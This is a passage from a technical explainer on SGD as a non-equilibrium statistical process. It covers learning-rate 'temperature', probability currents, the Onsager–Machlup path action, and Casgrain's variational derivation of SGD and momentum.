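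The paper also gives a reason not to treat η as a temperature. In its experiment, a small two-layer transformer was trained with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, and after 1,000 steps the learning rate was raised or lowered fivefold. The transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas a temperature proportional to η would make them fluctuate more, as they did in a linear model. The paper's explanation is that a large network has many minima and can move to one where the updates fluctuate less, while a linear model has only one minimum. This evidence comes from one small model on one task.

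### Currents instead of equilibrium

At equilibrium, a film of the particle looks the same when played backwards. The loops in position and velocity that Kunin and colleagues saw are consistent with equilibrium. Playing the film backwards also reverses the velocities, so the loops keep their direction, and a particle in a warm fluid makes them too. Circulation in the positions alone would rule out equilibrium, because it changes direction in the reversed film.

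Such circulation needs only two parameters. Let their curvatures be λ₁ and λ₂, and let c now be the covariance between the noise in the two. In the steady state, gradient descent has

⟨x₁x₂⟩ = ηc/(λ₁ + λ₂ − ηλ₁λ₂),

⟨x₁(k)x₂(k+1) − x₂(k)x₁(k+1)⟩ = η(λ₁ − λ₂)⟨x₁x₂⟩.

The second quantity is twice the average area the particle sweeps around the minimum per step. If the noise tends to push both parameters the same way, the one with the higher curvature returns to zero first, so the particle moves out along the diagonal and back along the flatter axis. The circulation vanishes only if c = 0 or the curvatures are equal, and in both cases the curvature matrix and the noise covariance matrix commute.

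Itin's *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) proves that, for a quadratic model of SGD with Gaussian noise, the steady state is reversible if and only if the curvature and noise matrices, suitably transformed, commute. Kunin and colleagues assume noise proportional to curvature, so their model has no circulation in the positions. Such circulation comes from the part of the noise this assumption leaves out. Itin also measured an asymmetry between forward and reversed pairs of states in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without assuming a steady state.

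Formulas from thermodynamics can fit training that is not at equilibrium. For networks with normalisation layers, an earlier theory treated weight decay as a pressure and half the squared length of the weights as a volume. One of its entropy relations matched a ResNet-18 to within about 3 per cent, although the noise did not have the fixed strength assumed in the theory. Itin shows that the relation follows from the scaling symmetry of the weights, so the match is not evidence of equilibrium.

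*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD minimises the average loss minus temperature times entropy, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. This describes how noise keeps the loss above its minimum, but it does not show that one temperature applies in all directions. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tested six ordinary SGD settings as possible temperature controls, and all six failed to satisfy the relation between fluctuations and friction that a true temperature requires. It recommends injecting artificial noise to get a real temperature. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise conclude that noise which varies with direction and position need not lead to an equilibrium distribution.

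Being out of equilibrium affects which minimum the particle finds. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a loss with one sharp valley and one flat valley, where the noise is proportional to the curvature. The particle is more likely to be in the flat valley than it would be at equilibrium.

### The probability of a path

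Noise gives every sequence of iterates a probability, and the probability defines an action. Suppose the kicks are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. The probability of a sequence is then proportional to exp(−S/(2η²σ²)), with

S = Σ |x(k+1) − x(k) + η∇f(x(k))|².

S is a discrete form of the Onsager–Machlup action. *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) derives the continuous form, the integral of |x′ + ∇f|² up to a constant, from noisy steps. The most probable path has the lowest S, so S has a true minimum, unlike the mechanical action. Its equation of motion has extra solutions that gradient descent never produces. With noise, these are the most likely paths by which the kicks carry the particle uphill.

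On the loss ½λx², the extra solution divides x by 1 − ηλ at every step, which is a descent run backwards. Summing the squares for a climb from the minimum to x gives S = ηλ(2 − ηλ)x². The probability of being at x then falls as

exp(−λ(2 − ηλ)x²/(2ησ²)),

a bell curve with variance ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). So the least action reproduces the exact steady-state variance at any stable learning rate. For general losses, *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution* (2024) shows that weak noise concentrates the paths between two fixed points around the path of least action.

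The action also measures irreversibility. Reversing a continuous path changes only the cross term 2x′ · ∇f, whose integral depends only on the change in the loss. A path is therefore exp(Δ/Θ) times as likely as its reverse, where Δ is the drop in the loss and Θ = ησ²/2. Around a closed loop Δ is zero, so both directions are equally likely and no current flows. If the noise varies with direction, this argument fails and one direction can be more likely. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) also separates the reversible and irreversible parts for general dynamics, and identifies the irreversible part with the circulating component of the drift.

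The Onsager–Machlup action already contains the update rule in its squared term, so it does not explain where the rule comes from. Any rule with Gaussian noise has such an action. The action also fits mini-batch noise imperfectly, since a finite dataset allows only finitely many steps from each point and most reversed paths have probability zero. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* handles this by adding artificial noise and taking it to zero at the end of the calculation.

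### An optimiser that has to estimate the gradient

Casgrain (2019), in *A Latent Variational Framework for Stochastic Optimization*, derives the update rule itself from an action with noise. The loss is random and unknown to the optimiser, which receives only noisy gradients. The optimiser's path must make the average action of the Bregman Lagrangian, plus a penalty on the final loss, stationary. The Euler–Lagrange equation then replaces the force with its best estimate from the gradients received so far, and adds a term that corrects the path as new gradients arrive.

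The algorithm then depends on the assumptions about the gradients. If they follow a random walk, the best estimate is the latest mini-batch gradient times a constant, and the equation leads to SGD. If they decay towards zero under random disturbances, the best estimate is a running average, which leads to the heavy-ball method after an approximation. Momentum then averages out noise, and the right β depends on how noisy the gradients are and how fast they change. For convex losses, Casgrain also proves the rate exp(−β_t) of the noiseless theory, multiplied by a factor that grows with the noise.

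Minimising the mechanical action favours climbing the loss when the end point is free, and the penalty on the final loss corrects this. In the earlier example, the frictionless particle climbed from x = 1 to x = 1.85. Adding ten times the final loss to the action moves the end to x = 0.11. But the loss along the way still enters with a minus sign, and the main theorem identifies only stationary paths, so a solution need not minimise the average action. Casgrain leaves open whether the framework can produce Adam.
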